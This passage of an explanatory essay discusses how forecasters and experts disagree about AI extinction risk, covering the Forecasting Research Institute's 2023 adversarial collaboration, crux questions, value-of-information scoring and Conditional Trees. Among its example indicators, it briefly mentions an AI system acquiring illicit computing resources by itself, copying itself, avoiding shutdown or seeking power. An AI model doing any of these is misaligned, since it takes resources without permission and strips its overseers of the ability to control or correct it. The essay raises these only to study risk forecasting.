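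That is good advice, and the missing model is the most serious limit on early tests. The villagers could move from cloudy water to a 74 per cent chance of a burst only because each view came with its own probability that the dam would burst. Without such numbers, a successful early prediction shows that someone understands current AI systems, but not how much that should change anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. People who accept the narrower tests can still hardly avoid the larger question, because governments have to decide how much to spend on the danger. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence and that expert guesses may be the best available. But he argues that policymakers needn't ask experts for single probabilities, and recommends other ways of expressing the uncertainty.

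*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* ends with a remedy similar to the villagers' test. The rival sides should agree beforehand on an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move everyone's estimate. The paper's example is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources by itself.

### Looking for early signs that divide the two sides

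The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find such events. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on ordinary forecasting questions, and the other two were experts. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

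Their main task was to find cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would do most to change each side's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The estimates themselves hardly converged:

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many of the participants who changed their numbers said it wasn't because of arguments they heard during the project. The groups could summarise each other's reasoning well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

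One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. This crux meets the requirement in the 2026 essay, since a positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the worried group. But the researchers expected that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

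That is less surprising than it sounds, because moving a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent takes evidence of about 208 to 1, and few single events are that informative. The 5 per cent figure is also an average over the possible answers, taken before the answer is known. Suppose a sceptic gives METR's finding a 1 per cent chance and would raise their estimate to 5 per cent if it came. Without the finding, their estimate should fall only from 0.12 to about 0.07 per cent. The finding would raise their estimate about fortyfold, but because they think it unlikely, it adds little to the average. The Forecasting Research Institute remarks that if one question could settle most of such a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

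The final outcome would be little better as evidence. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the worried group will have given that result a probability of 80 per cent and the sceptics 99.88 per cent, so it would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. People could easily learn more about who was right from a few good early indicators than from another seven decades of survival.

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried participants' best questions were about research into making AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though widely discussed, weren't strong cruxes for either group. This suggests that growth figures over the next few years won't resolve much of the disagreement, but it doesn't directly assess Barnett's test, which needs a far more thorough change in the economy.

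They also disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it would. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Even a century without harm from AI would therefore be weak evidence against the sceptics' own long-term forecast.

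In a companion project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, which produced 75 questions. They measured each question's "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate, with each possible answer weighted by how probable they think it is. Eight superforecasters then compared 13 of the questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. On average, the experts' questions with answers due in 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asked the public about the four most informative early indicators and about whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

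Eight people is a very small sample, and the score measures how much they *expect* to change their minds. Nobody yet knows whether they will change them, and by the right amount, when the answers arrive. The method also assumes that the two sides can share a list of questions. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often start from different views of the world, and suggests borrowing the other person's whole model and filling in one's own probabilities.

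Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030, and one group's short-range forecasts may then prove clearly better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far anyone should then trust that group's estimate for 2100. A group that had correctly predicted which dangerous abilities AI systems would develop, and how well safety methods would control them, would deserve more credit on extinction than one that had only been right about how fast the technology would improve, because many people on the other side also expected rapid improvement.
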